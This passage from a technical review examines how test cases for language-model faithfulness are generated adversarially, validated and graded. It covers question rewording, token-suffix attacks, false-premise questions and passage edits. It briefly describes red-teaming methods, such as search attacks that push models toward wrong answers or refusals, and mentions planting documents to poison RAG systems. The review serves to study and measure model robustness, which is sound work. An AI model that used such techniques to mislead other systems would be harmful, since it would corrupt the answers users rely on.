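Some of the successful attacks produced a refusal instead of a false answer. Three of the methods that Sharma and colleagues ran on open models use the model's internal calculations to make the reply "Unable to answer" more probable. The black-box methods are not designed to elicit this phrase, but it also counts as a success for them, and about 23% of the failures they produced involved some form of abstention.

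A refusal is a mistake when the passage contains the answer, but it is over-abstention rather than an unsupported answer. A 50% success rate therefore does not mean that the model invented an answer in half of the cases.

In one example, MiniMax M2.1 correctly named the Yangsan Fault when asked for the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake in South Korea. When asked for the "leading theory" instead, it replied that it could not answer from the passage. In the passage, two institutes disagree after the fault is first suspected, so the two questions may not be equivalent and the refusal may be partly justified.

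A search is likely to find such borderline cases because a small change in meaning is an easy way to change the reply. Sharma and colleagues measured this with GCG, a method that replaces individual words in the question. In a small test on FaithEval, they used a rough similarity measure during the search and applied the equivalence check only at the end. At the strictest similarity setting, the apparent success rate against Gemma 3 1B fell from 80% to 20% after the check. At the loosest setting, it fell from 100% to 7%. Most of the model's apparent failures came from changes to the question's meaning.

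Some effective attacks do not depend on a change in meaning. One method keeps the original wording and adds at most three tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end. When it added the letter "A" to the question about the earthquake's initial suspected cause, Llama 3.2 1B listed options as if for a multiple-choice test and picked the wrong one. On FaithEval, the method succeeded on 81.5% of the questions that Llama 3.2 3B had first answered faithfully. The added letter has no bearing on the correct answer, so this kind of failure is clearer evidence of fragility than one caused by a paraphrase that may have changed the question's meaning.

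### False premises without feedback

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) do not show the attacker the tested model's replies. They argue that this feedback could inflate success rates. The attacker reads a SQuAD passage and writes three questions about it, making one attempt at each. One requires deep comprehension, one is easy but meant to catch careless checking, and one contains a false premise. For a passage about the Normans, the attacker might ask how their Mediterranean origins influenced their architecture, "given that the Normans were originally from Southern France".

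Eight models wrote questions about 500 passages, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered them, giving 24,000 replies in total. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply was faithful, although one of the judges was Llama 3.1 70B, which had also written some of the replies. Questions with false premises led to unfaithful replies in 7.6% of cases for the 8B model and 7.9% for the 70B model, compared with 3.9% and 3.4% for comprehension questions.

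These rates are far below those of Sharma and colleagues, but the two teams used different models, passages, questions and graders, so the difference does not measure the value of feedback. A false premise also changes the question, so a faithful reply has to correct the premise, whereas a reworded question should keep its original answer. The comparison by Huang and colleagues is better evidence on feedback because they kept the models and original questions the same.

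Alotaibi and colleagues also provide another test of self-attack, which does not support Yu and colleagues' claim. Llama 3.1 8B gave unfaithful replies to only 2.5% of its own questions, its lowest rate for any of the eight attackers. The 70B model's rate on its own questions was 2.9%, its third lowest. Questions from Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest attackers, had the highest success rates against the two Llama models, at 10.3% and 13.0%. As with Alpaca-7B in ReEval, badly formed questions could partly explain a small model's apparent strength as an attacker.

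### Searching over passages

Search can also change the passage, as Jia and Liang's AddSent and AddAny did in 2017. *TASA* (2022) alters the sentence that contains the answer and adds a sentence that points to a wrong answer. The attack exploits models' tendency to match keywords, and it misled three question-answering models across five datasets.

More recent methods revise passages repeatedly, but not always by searching against the tested model. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 in three roles to write evidence for a false claim. A planner drafts the evidence, a reviewer flags conflicts with well-known facts, and a refiner rewrites it over several rounds. The aim is evidence that is hard for a model to disprove. *PrismRAG* (2025) gives the generator its rejected distracting passage and the reason for the rejection, then asks for a better one. In both cases the generator responds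 to criticism of the text, which can make a passage more convincing without fitting it to one model's weaknesses.

These tests differ from corpus poisoning, in which an attacker tries to steer a RAG system's answers by planting documents in the collection it searches. The result doesn't have to be a valid test case.

The objective that Sharma and colleagues use for questions could be adapted to passages by fixing the question *q* and varying the passage:

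*c*\* = argmax E[*H*(*q*, *c*′, *y*)], over all *c*′ in *V*(*q*, *a*′)

Here *V*(*q*, *a*′) is the set of passages that support the expected answer *a*′ and no other. The equivalence check would no longer work, because answer swapping deliberately changes the meaning of the passage. The program would have to check whether each candidate supports *a*′ alone, and mistakes in that check would accumulate across candidates. Suppose 9% of the candidates were faulty, as in ReEval's swapped passages, and a search tried ten candidates per question with a checker that missed every faulty one. About 61% of the questions would then have at least one faulty passage, assuming the faults were independent. The search would tend to select those passages, since a model that reads them correctly will not give the expected answer.

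## Checking that a generated test case is valid

A wrong answer counts against the tested model only if the altered passage has one right answer and the grader can recognise it. Generator models sometimes write faulty passages, and graders sometimes reject correct answers. Either mistake can make the tested model look less faithful than it is.

A test case consists of a passage *p*′, a question *q* and an expected answer *a*′. It is valid if a careful reader can derive *a*′ from *p*′ (the support condition) and cannot derive any other answer to *q*, apart from rewordings of *a*′ (the uniqueness condition). These are the "if" and "only-if" conditions that Ming and colleagues use in FaithEval.

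Suppose a program changes the opening date of the Forth Bridge in a passage to 1902 but leaves in a sentence about the bridge's centenary in 1990. The case fails the uniqueness check because the passage supports both 1902 and, through the centenary, 1890. If the program gives 1902 as the date of a repair instead, the case fails the support check because the passage doesn't support 1902 as the opening date.

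Checking that the text supports an answer is easier than checking that the answer is unique, because checking uniqueness means looking for evidence for every other possible answer rather than for just one.

### What ReEval's annotators checked

Yu and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, check 500 swapped passages and 1,000 enriched ones. Three workers read each passage and decided whether it could lead them to the correct answer. A passage passed if at least two of them said it could. To exclude people who clicked at random, the researchers used 10% of the data as control items with known verdicts and accepted work only from people who got at least 90% of these right.

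The pass rate was 90.8% for swapped passages, 92.4% for enriched passages made by searching with the question, and 88.8% for enriched passages made by searching with the original passage.

These figures measure only whether the passage supports the expected answer. A worker could honestly approve a passage that also supports two other answers, so the share of fully valid cases may be lower. But the workers probably rejected some sound passages too. If each worker was wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong on 2.8%, and a measured 90.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 93%.

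Testers can check a test case by hiding the expected answer and asking people to answer the question from the passage. If several careful readers give a different answer, the case is probably faulty. Jia and Liang tested people this way on passages to which they had added sentences. Ming and colleagues did the same with a sample of their science passages containing false claims, and people scored 95%.

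### What FaithEval's checks add

Ming and colleagues began checking the passages while GPT-4o was still writing them. For documents that contradict each other, they had GPT-4o explain whether the new passage supported the new answer and whether every mention of the old answer was gone. They found that asking for these explanations made the passages much better.

GPT-4o-mini then checked each case for support and uniqueness, and the researchers discarded those that failed. For example, a passage that attributed a floating branch to magnetism would fail if it also mentioned that wood is buoyant. The final check depended on the task.

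| Task | Final check | Cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is missing | Majority vote of three workers | About 2,400 |
| Documents disagree | Majority vote of three workers | About 1,500 |
| False science passages | Every word of the expected answer appears in the passage | About 1,000 |

The majority votes are stronger evidence than ReEval's because the workers had to consider both conditions. The word check is the weakest of the three because it would accept a passage that denies that wood is magnetic, and it cannot detect a second answer. Only 68.9% of the science passages contained the whole answer phrase, but the others may still be valid, since a passage can support an answer in different words. In a pilot study, human verdicts almost always matched the word check.

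The evidence that GPT-4o-mini is reliable is that it agreed with GPT-4o more than 95% of the time. But GPT-4o also wrote the passages, and two models from the same company may miss the same faults. High agreement is also easy to reach when most cases are valid. If 95% of cases were valid, a judge that approved everything would agree with a perfect judge 95% of the time. The share of faulty passages that GPT-4o-mini caught would be a more useful measure.

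A model judge can also make the test too easy. If GPT-4o-mini misreads a valid but difficult passage, it may reject the passage, and the test loses a case that other models might also have failed.

### Five of GPT-4's errors

Yu and colleagues published five of GPT-4's errors, so readers can check whether the model or the test case was at fault. The first three come from swapped passages and the last two from enriched ones.

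| Question | Expected answer | GPT-4's answer | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought the idea of castles to England? | British rulers | William the Conqueror | Test case |
| Is Baga Beach in North or South Goa? | South Goa | North Goa | Mainly the model |
| What is the baby elephant's name in *The Jungle Book*? | Dumbo | Hathi | Model |
| How long does a Canadian prime minister stay in office? | Until he or she resigns, is dismissed or dies | Usually around 5 years | Test case |
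| What percentage of the Earth's surface is water? | 78% | 70% | Test case |

In the castles passage, the generator model changed the answer to "British rulers" but left the next two sentences, which describe William the Conqueror advancing through England and establishing 36 castles between 1066 and 1087. A reader looking for the person who brought castles to England therefore has good reason to name William.

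The passage about Baga Beach clearly places it in South Goa, "at the north end" of a stretch of coast that includes Candolim and Calangute. A beach in South Goa can be at the north end of a stretch of coast, so the passage does not contradict the expected answer, and GPT-4 was wrong. But the test case is weak because a hasty reader could mistake "north end" for the answer, and a reader who knows that Calangute is in North Goa would notice that something is wrong.

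According to the passage about Canada, the prime minister serves "for an indefinite term, usually around 5 years". The passage ends with the statement that Justin Trudeau remains in office until he resigns, is dismissed or dies. Both are reasonable answers to the question. The passage also gives terms of about five years for provincial and territorial officials, so ChatGPT may have applied that figure to the prime minister when it merged the sources.

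The passage about water begins with oceans covering "roughly 78%" of the Earth and ends with seas covering "more than 70%" of its surface. GPT-4 answered 70%, leaving out "more than", but the passage supports this answer about as well as the expected one, and 70% is closer to the true figure of about 71%.

Only the elephant case looks sound. The passage calls Dumbo the baby elephant and gives that name to no one else.

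All five passages contain the expected answer or nearly the same words, so all could have passed ReEval's human check, but three fail on uniqueness. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such faults are.

### How faulty cases affect a score

Even without knowing which cases are faulty, a tester can calculate how much they could have changed a score. Let *v* be the share of valid cases and *F* the observed failure rate. If the model fails on a share *f* of the valid cases and a share *g* of the faulty ones, then:

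*F* = *vf* + (1 − *v*)*g*

The tester wants to know *f* but cannot observe *g*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. This gives a range:

(*F* − (1 − *v*)) / *v* ≤ *f* ≤ *F* / *v*

The model fails on every faulty case at the lower limit and gives the expected answer on all of them at the upper limit. A negative lower limit becomes zero, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1.

GPT-4 failed on 15.27% of the swapped passages from Natural Questions, and 90.8% of the sampled passages passed the human check. The limits are therefore:

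- lower: (0.1527 − 0.092) / 0.908 = 6.7%
- upper: 0.1527 / 0.908 = 16.8%

GPT-4's true failure rate is probably below the observed 15.27%, because a model that reads the passage is unlikely to give an answer that the passage does not support. If GPT-4 failed on 80% of the faulty cases, its failure rate on the valid ones would be 8.7%.

This calculation makes three assumptions:

- Every passage that passed the human check is valid. If another 6.1% of all cases failed on uniqueness, the lower limit would fall to zero, and faulty cases could explain all of GPT-4's errors.
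- The sample of 500 represents the cases behind GPT-4's score, which include only questions that it answered correctly before the alteration. Sampling error alone widens the range to between 4.0% and 17.3%.
- The grader marked every reply correctly.

Faulty cases can also distort comparisons between models. If two models face the same cases, the faulty ones can change the gap between their scores by at most their share of the set, which is 9.2 points here. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher than Alpaca-7B and 7 points higher than ChatGPT, so only its lead over Alpaca-7B is too large for faulty cases to explain. The 9.2-point limit is approximate because normalised accuracy uses a slightly different set of questions for each model.

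For enriched passages, GPT-4 had to answer correctly from both versions of the passage, so a test case is valid only if both versions are. Yu and colleagues report pass rates of 92.4% and 88.8% for the two kinds of passage, but no rate for pairs. The share of pairs in which both passages pass could be anywhere from 81.2% to 88.8%, depending on how often both passages for a question are faulty. GPT-4's observed failure rate was 26.45%.

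| Overlap between faults | Valid pairs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 9.4% | 32.6% |
| As expected by chance | 82.1% | 10.4% | 32.2% |
| As much as possible | 88.8% | 17.2% | 29.8% |

These ranges are also based on the assumption that every supported passage has only one answer. The assumption is riskier for enriched passages because the added text can contain a second answer, as it did in both published errors from such passages.

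The same calculation supports FaithEval's result on the false science passages, where GPT-4o failed on 52.5% of cases. If the human score of 95% is a fair estimate of the share of valid cases, GPT-4o's failure rate on valid cases was between 50% and 55%. Even if every passage without the whole answer phrase were faulty, that rate would be at least 31%. Faulty cases could therefore explain much of GPT-4's failure rate in ReEval, but not GPT-4o's in FaithEval.

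### Grading the reply

A valid test case still needs a grader that recognises the right answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several graders with human graders on 1,288 answers from eight models. In one case, the question was when the takeover of Enniscorthy, an Irish town, ended, and the expected answer was "30 April". A model replied that the text did not give the exact date, but then reasoned that the takeover started on Thursday 27 April and lasted until Sunday, so it ended on 30 April 1916.

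| Grader | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reply must be identical to "30 April" | Wrong |
| F1 | Measures how many words the reply shares with "30 April" | 0.12 out of 1 |
| Entailment | The question and reply together must imply the expected answer | Should be correct |
| Model judge | Qwen 2.5 72B compares the reply with the expected answer | Correct |

F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of the reply's words that match the expected answer, with recall (*R*), the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the reply:

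F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 conventionally ignores the word "the". Without it, the reply has 32 words, two of which match, so precision is 2/32, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.12. The model would have scored 1 if it had replied only "30 April".

The human annotator and Qwen both accepted the reply. The reply implies the expected answer, but its opening statement that the date is missing could mislead a small entailment model. FaithEval's looser rule would wrongly count the reply as an abstention because it contains the word "not".

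Across all answers, the correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Ho and colleagues did not test the entailment model that ReEval uses. Yu and colleagues inspected that model's decisions by hand and called it "mostly reliable", but gave no error rate.

Model judges were weakest on questions about jobs, where Qwen's correlation with human judgments was 0.35. In one case, the expected answer was "actor", and the reply listed actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer. Qwen accepted the reply, but the human annotator rejected it. Graders need a rule for replies that contain the right answer along with wrong ones.

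Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of the 200 questions they sampled because the expected answer in the original dataset was wrong. A test case can therefore be faulty before anyone alters the passage. ReEval reduces this risk by keeping only questions where ChatGPT's answer from the original passage matched the expected answer. This check can miss an error if ChatGPT makes the same mistake as the dataset.

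### Judges that know the real answer

After answer swapping, the expected answer is usually false, so a model judge may mark a faithful reply as wrong because it contradicts what the judge learned in training.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen model judges for this problem. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answer, the answer the judge must treat as correct. For a question about the best goalkeeper, a plausible replacement for Gianluigi Buffon was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges then graded sentences that gave either the original answer or the replacement.

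The table shows how many percentage points the judges' accuracy fell on Natural Questions when a false answer replaced the original reference.

| Judge | Plausible replacement | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The judges made most of their additional mistakes on replies that matched the false reference. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.9%, averaged over equal numbers of matching and non-matching replies. If it graded all the non-matching replies correctly, it rejected about 32% of the matching ones. In an answer-swapping test, those rejections would look like hallucinations by the tested model, even though they came from the judge relying on its memory.

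The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, which shows that the judges could do the task. The judges also did better on facts that change quickly, which they were less likely to have memorized firmly. A higher rate of apparent failures on well-known facts can therefore come from a biased judge as well as from a tested model that relies on memory.

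Better prompts only partly helped GPT-4o. Stronger instructions reduced its loss on random replacements from 37.3 to 22.5 points, but reduced its loss on plausible ones only from 13.0 to 11.2. Asking it to reason first reduced the loss on plausible replacements to 8.1 points but increased the loss on random ones to 40.3.

FaithEval avoids this problem on the science passages because a program checks whether the reply mentions the expected answer. However, the program also marks a reply correct if it mentions the answer in order to reject it. ReEval's entailment model is small and compares two short texts, so it may have learned too few facts to be biased in this way, but no one has tested it on false references.

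### Agreement with human graders

Sharma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether the reworded questions kept their meaning and whether the replies were faithful. A reply counted as faithful only if the passage supported every important claim and the reply avoided invented details and contradictions, expressed suitable uncertainty and drew fair conclusions.

Two people graded 150 of the same examples. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

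κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Decision | Judge and annotator 1 | Judge and annotator 2 | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply a hallucination? | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
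| Do the two questions mean the same? | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, but it was stricter than either of them. Of the replies it flagged, 25% were not hallucinations according to one annotator, and 13% according to the other. It missed few or none of the replies that the annotators considered hallucinations. The reported attack success rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

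The two attacks on closed models probably make this worse, because they tend to keep rewordings whose replies the judge wrongly flags. The 150 examples were a random sample across models, datasets and attacks, so they do not show how often the judge was wrong specifically about successful attacks.

One published test case seems to have been wrongly counted as revealing a hallucination. The passage describes a disease in which living cancer cells pass between Tasmanian devils through bites, but concludes that it is best described as a "non-infectious, cell-cycle disease". The original question asked for the best description of the disease, while the reworded one asked for a "specific, modern biological classification". MiniMax M2.1 answered "transmissible cancer", which matches the passage's description of how the disease spreads. The reworded question is also narrower than the original, so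 the two may not be equivalent.

### The same outputs under two judges

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge can change a result. Nine open models turned lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences, which is a different task from question answering. Some lists were true, and in others the researchers had swapped names, dates or places. A judge then rated how faithful each text was to its list, from 1 to 5.

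Texts based on false facts scored 0.049 points lower than texts based on true ones when Kimi K3 judged them, and 0.177 points lower when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same texts. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could have concluded that models are clearly less faithful to facts they do not believe.

This problem was hard to see from DeepSeek's general accuracy. Its scores were within one point of the human score on 81% of 540 texts that people had also rated. The problem was clearer on a further 108 texts, which the researchers had not used to refine the judge's prompt. DeepSeek scored 0.35 on these and Kimi scored 0.71, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

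Even Kimi was biased towards texts whose facts were true. On the texts that people had rated, it scored 0.35 points higher than people did when the facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when they were false. This difference of 0.19 points is almost four times the effect measured with Kimi, so the bias may explain the whole effect. To detect such a bias, testers need to compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for altered and unaltered cases, because a single agreement figure for all cases can hide it.

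## What a wrong answer shows about the model

Even if a test case is valid and the grader is right, a wrong answer can have several causes. Two more things must be true before a tester can conclude that the model fails to use what it receives. The model must have been able to answer the seed case reliably, and its later mistake must have come from a failure to use the passage. A tester can't establish either from the score alone.

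### Five wrong replies to one question

Here is another invented passage about the Forth Bridge:

> The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth. Work on it began in 1894, and it opened eight years later. The road bridge beside it opened in 1964.

In the original passage, work on the Forth Bridge began in 1882, so the bridge opened in 1890. The altered passage changes only the start date, so the expected answer to "When did the Forth Bridge open?" is now 1902. Suppose five models each give a different wrong answer.

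| Reply | Probable cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | Memory overrode the passage | The model also answers 1890 closed-book |
| 1964 | Nearby text distracted the model | It answers 1902 once the tester deletes the last sentence |
| 1894 | The model misread the relevant sentence | It still answers 1894 without the last sentence |
| 1886 | The model made a faulty inference | It gives the start year and the interval correctly when asked for each, so it subtracted instead of adding |
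| "The passage does not give the date" | The model refused | It gives no date, although the passage is sufficient |

The answer 1890 suggests that the model relied on memory, because nothing in the passage leads to it. But the model may have either overlooked the altered date or read it and rejected it. Asking when work began according to the passage would help to distinguish these cases. If the model answers 1894, it can at least read the new date.

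When a question has only two possible answers, returning the old one is weak evidence that the model answered from memory. In Yu and colleagues' Baga Beach case, the only wrong choice was the old answer, North Goa. GPT-4 may have given it from memory or because it misread the passage. A tester could give the beach and the region invented names and ask again. If GPT-4 still chose the north, its memory of Goa could not be the reason.

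A refusal is ambiguous too. The model may have failed to work out the date, or it may have worked it out but refused to answer because the date conflicted with its memory.

Many studies sort replies more coarsely than this. *Task Matters* (2025), for example, records which of two conflicting answers a model gives, or whether it gives neither. In the example above, "neither" would cover four of the five replies.

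Looking inside the model has not settled the matter. Some researchers have looked for attention heads (the components that move information between words) that favour either the model's memory or the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

### Some correct answers would not survive a harmless edit

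Under normalised accuracy, every model starts at 100%, so its score can only go down. If some of its correct answers on the original passages were lucky, the score will fall even after an edit that doesn't make the questions harder.

Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 400, depending on small details of wording. It answers about 800 correctly from the original passages. A tester keeps those 800 and rewords their passages without changing the answers. The model gets the reliable 600 right again, but only about half of the other 200, so it scores about 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. Its score on these questions has dropped 12.5 points from 100%, although it would still answer about 80% of the full 1,000 correctly.

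In general, if *p* is a model's chance of answering a question correctly from any harmless version of the passage, its expected normalised accuracy after a harmless edit is:

E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

Here E is the average over all questions. The result is 100% only if every *p* is 0 or 1, meaning the model never answers by luck.

A model's single attempt at a question can be unreliable. ChatGPT, once given worked examples, answered some of the questions it had failed closed-book during seed selection. This unreliability may explain part of GPT-4's 15-point loss on ReEval's swapped Natural Questions passages, but ReEval does not measure how much.

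With worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 65.33% on the swapped passages both with and without normalisation. Yu and colleagues therefore seem to have relied on its earlier success without examples, rather than checking that it could answer from the original passages with the new prompt. Some of its errors may come from the prompt rather than the swapped answer.

The tester can measure these effects with a control, in which the same generator model rewrites the same passages to a similar extent but keeps the answer. If a model scored 95% on the control passages and 85% on the swapped ones, luck and rewriting would account for about 5 of the 15 points lost, and the changed answer for the other 10. Those 10 points would still combine the help that memory gives on the control passages with any errors it causes on the swapped ones.

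Wikipedia's edit history can supply rewrites that no model wrote, for use as controls. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) pairs older and newer versions of a passage and keeps the pairs whose newer version still contains the annotated answers.

Testers can also include every question, not just those the model originally answered correctly, and count changes in both directions. In the example with 1,000 questions, the harmless edit turns about 100 correct answers into wrong ones and about 100 wrong answers into correct ones, so the net change is about zero, whereas normalised accuracy counts only the answers that became wrong.

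### Answer position and types of failure

If a model misses parts of a passage, its accuracy may depend on where the answer is. Yu and colleagues tested this on the 2,678 swapped Natural Questions passages that contain the answer exactly once. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.84% when the answer was in the first third of the passage, 82.46% in the middle third and 83.36% in the last third. Scores for ChatGPT and Claude 2 varied by less than 2 points, and PaLM scored about 4 points higher when the answer was at the end than when it was at the start. Only Alpaca-7B clearly did worse when the answer came later in the passage.

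GPT-4's errors are therefore unlikely to come mainly from neglecting one part of the passage. But only about 550 answers were in the last third, so the test could miss a difference of 3 or 4 points. It also cannot detect misreading that is equally common throughout the passage, or distinguish misreading from reliance on memory.

Sharma and colleagues looked at the failures themselves. They had a language model label each successful attack in their study of reworded questions, using five categories:

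- Abstention means that the model refused, hedged or reported too little information.
- Grounding means that it added unsupported or invented content.
- Comprehension means that it misread the passage.
- Reasoning means that it drew an invalid inference from the right evidence.
- Task following means that it did not answer the question or ignored an instruction.

The table shows the percentage of failures with each label for the two attacks on closed models and two of the attacks on open ones.

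| Attack | Abstention | Grounding | Comprehension | Reasoning | Task following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, closed models | 23.4 | 19.6 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 13.1 |
| SECA-BB, closed models | 22.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| PAIR, open models | 44.3 | 8.5 | 21.7 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| SECA-GB, open models | 56.4 | 5.9 | 21.3 | 17.6 | 12.2 |

Faulty reasoning was the most common label for closed models, and abstention was the most common for open ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate of abstention to attacks such as SECA-GB, which are designed to make the reply "Unable to answer" more probable. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PAIR has no such target and still produced abstentions in 44.3% of its failures on open models. The open models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and may abstain more readily.

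These labels do not show how often memory overrode the passage, because an answer from memory and an invented detail would probably both count as grounding failures. A failure can also have more than one label, or none. For SECA-BB, the label percentages add up to 80.8%, so at least 19% of its failures had no label. Human annotators checked the judgments about hallucination and equivalence, but not these labels.

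### Real documents that correct a false belief

Answer swapping usually replaces a true answer with a false one, whereas a retrieval system more often gives the model accurate information that it lacks. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested whether models accept such corrections. In one case, a model answered closed-book that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera.

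They used six open-book datasets, including Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA, and prepared a separate set of cases for each model in three stages:

1. The model answers every question closed-book, and the researchers save its answers.
2. They remove the questions that the model answered correctly, using a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers. An entailment model then removes answers that the document supports, such as one that is merely too broad. What remains is a set of false answers that conflict with real documents.
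3. The model answers the remaining questions with the document in the prompt. Its reply counts as a correct update, a retained answer (wrong and identical to the closed-book one) or an incorrect update (wrong in a new way).

For Llama 2 7B, the second stage reduced 12,836 Natural Questions cases to 6,916 by removing 5,617 that the model could already answer and 303 without a real conflict.

When the researchers skipped this filtering and graded by exact match, the share of retained answers rose to between 2.1% and 9.2%, depending on the dataset. Many of these were correct answers in different words, so there was no reason for them to change.

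| Tested model | Retained, range over datasets | Retained, average | Correct update, average | Incorrect update, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4–3.4% | 1.6% | 77.0% | 21.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1–6.2% | 2.2% | 77.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.1–12.0% | 3.5% | 80.6% | 15.9% |

The three open models in the main experiment, including Mistral 7B, kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. GPT-3.5 reached 12.0% on the TriviaQA dataset. These figures may be slightly low, because a model that reworded its old answer would count as having changed it.

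About a fifth of the answers changed to something else that the grader marked wrong. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions and found that many were not clear reading errors: 42 had the wrong format, 10 were valid alternatives, and 13 were right where the dataset was wrong. Counting all such answers as reading errors would therefore exaggerate how much bigger a problem poor reading is than stubborn memory.

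About a third were clearer failures. Mixtral misread a table in 12 cases, picked the wrong detail from the document in 13, gave an answer that was not in the document in 4, and wrongly reported that the answer was missing in 5. If this sample is typical, it made such errors on about 7% of the Natural Questions cases, compared with the 1.7% in which it kept its old answer.

### When the remembered answer is also in the passage

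Many of the retained answers also appeared in the document the model was given. For example, when asked closed-book for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model answered Beyoncé. It gave the same answer when given a document that names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. A model is more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if that answer also appears in the document, a tendency Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias.

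For Llama 2 7B, the remembered answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all documents, depending on the dataset, but in 32% to 88% of those where the model kept that answer. Its presence in a document made the model 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep it.

This correlation could have another cause, since a document that mentions several candidate answers is harder to read anyway. Kortukov and colleagues therefore ran two interventions. The first masked the remembered answer wherever it appeared in the document by replacing its first token with a space. The second added the remembered answer after the document, following the words "Unrelated text:". The table shows the share of retained answers, averaged over the six datasets.

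| Tested model | Original document | Remembered answer masked | Remembered answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.2% | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 2.4% | 6.1% |

Adding the remembered answer had a large effect, even when a label marked it as irrelevant. On SQuAD, it raised Llama 2 7B's retention from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered its correct updates from 90.3% to 77.3%.

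Masking reduced retention but hardly helped the open models answer correctly. Llama 2 7B's share of correct updates changed by less than a percentage point on every dataset, so most of the affected answers became wrong in a different way. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that the model also had trouble reading some of these documents. Masking may have added to this trouble by damaging the text.

The second intervention does not fully separate memory from distraction. It adds only the answer the model remembered, but any plausible wrong answer next to the question might mislead a model. Adding a different wrong answer of the same type would show how much of the effect depends on memory.

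Complete answer swapping cannot reveal this bias because it removes the old answer from the passage. Incomplete swapping can trigger it by accident, as when Alpaca-7B left the old answer in part of a passage. Real documents often contain outdated answers too, because they describe the past as well as the present. For questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's remembered answer on 23% to 34% of the source web pages, and roughly half of those answers were wrong.

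### How far results from invented falsehoods carry over

The low rates of retention contrast with results from invented passages, such as those in ConFiQA, where GPT-4o often gave the original answer. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that studies seem to contradict each other on whether models favour memory or the passage. One possible explanation is that models accept real documents more readily than invented ones.

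The tests also differ in how strongly the model is likely to remember its answer. Kortukov and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered wrongly closed-book, often with little more than a guess, whereas ConFiQA contradicts facts that a model has probably seen many times. The prompts differed too, since Kortukov and colleagues told models to take the answer from the document or use the document to answer.

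The differences between their datasets fit the idea that strength matters. Mixtral kept its answers most often on TriviaQA and SearchQA, where it also answered the most questions correctly from memory, about 85%. But with so few errors left, an unusually large share of them may have been correct answers that the dataset or grader marked wrong.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested the strength of memory more directly with 450 questions, mostly about creative works. A single sentence before each question gave a false answer, and visits to the subject's Wikipedia page were used to estimate how well models knew the fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Popularity made little difference for four of the five models tested, but the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed the sentence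 94.7% of the time for the least popular subjects and 72.0% for the most popular.

The results changed when the prompt first showed the model its own closed-book answer and then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and all five models followed it less often on popular subjects. A strong memory therefore seems to matter most when something in the prompt cues the model to recall it. FaithEval's science questions may have cued recall by listing the true answer among the options.

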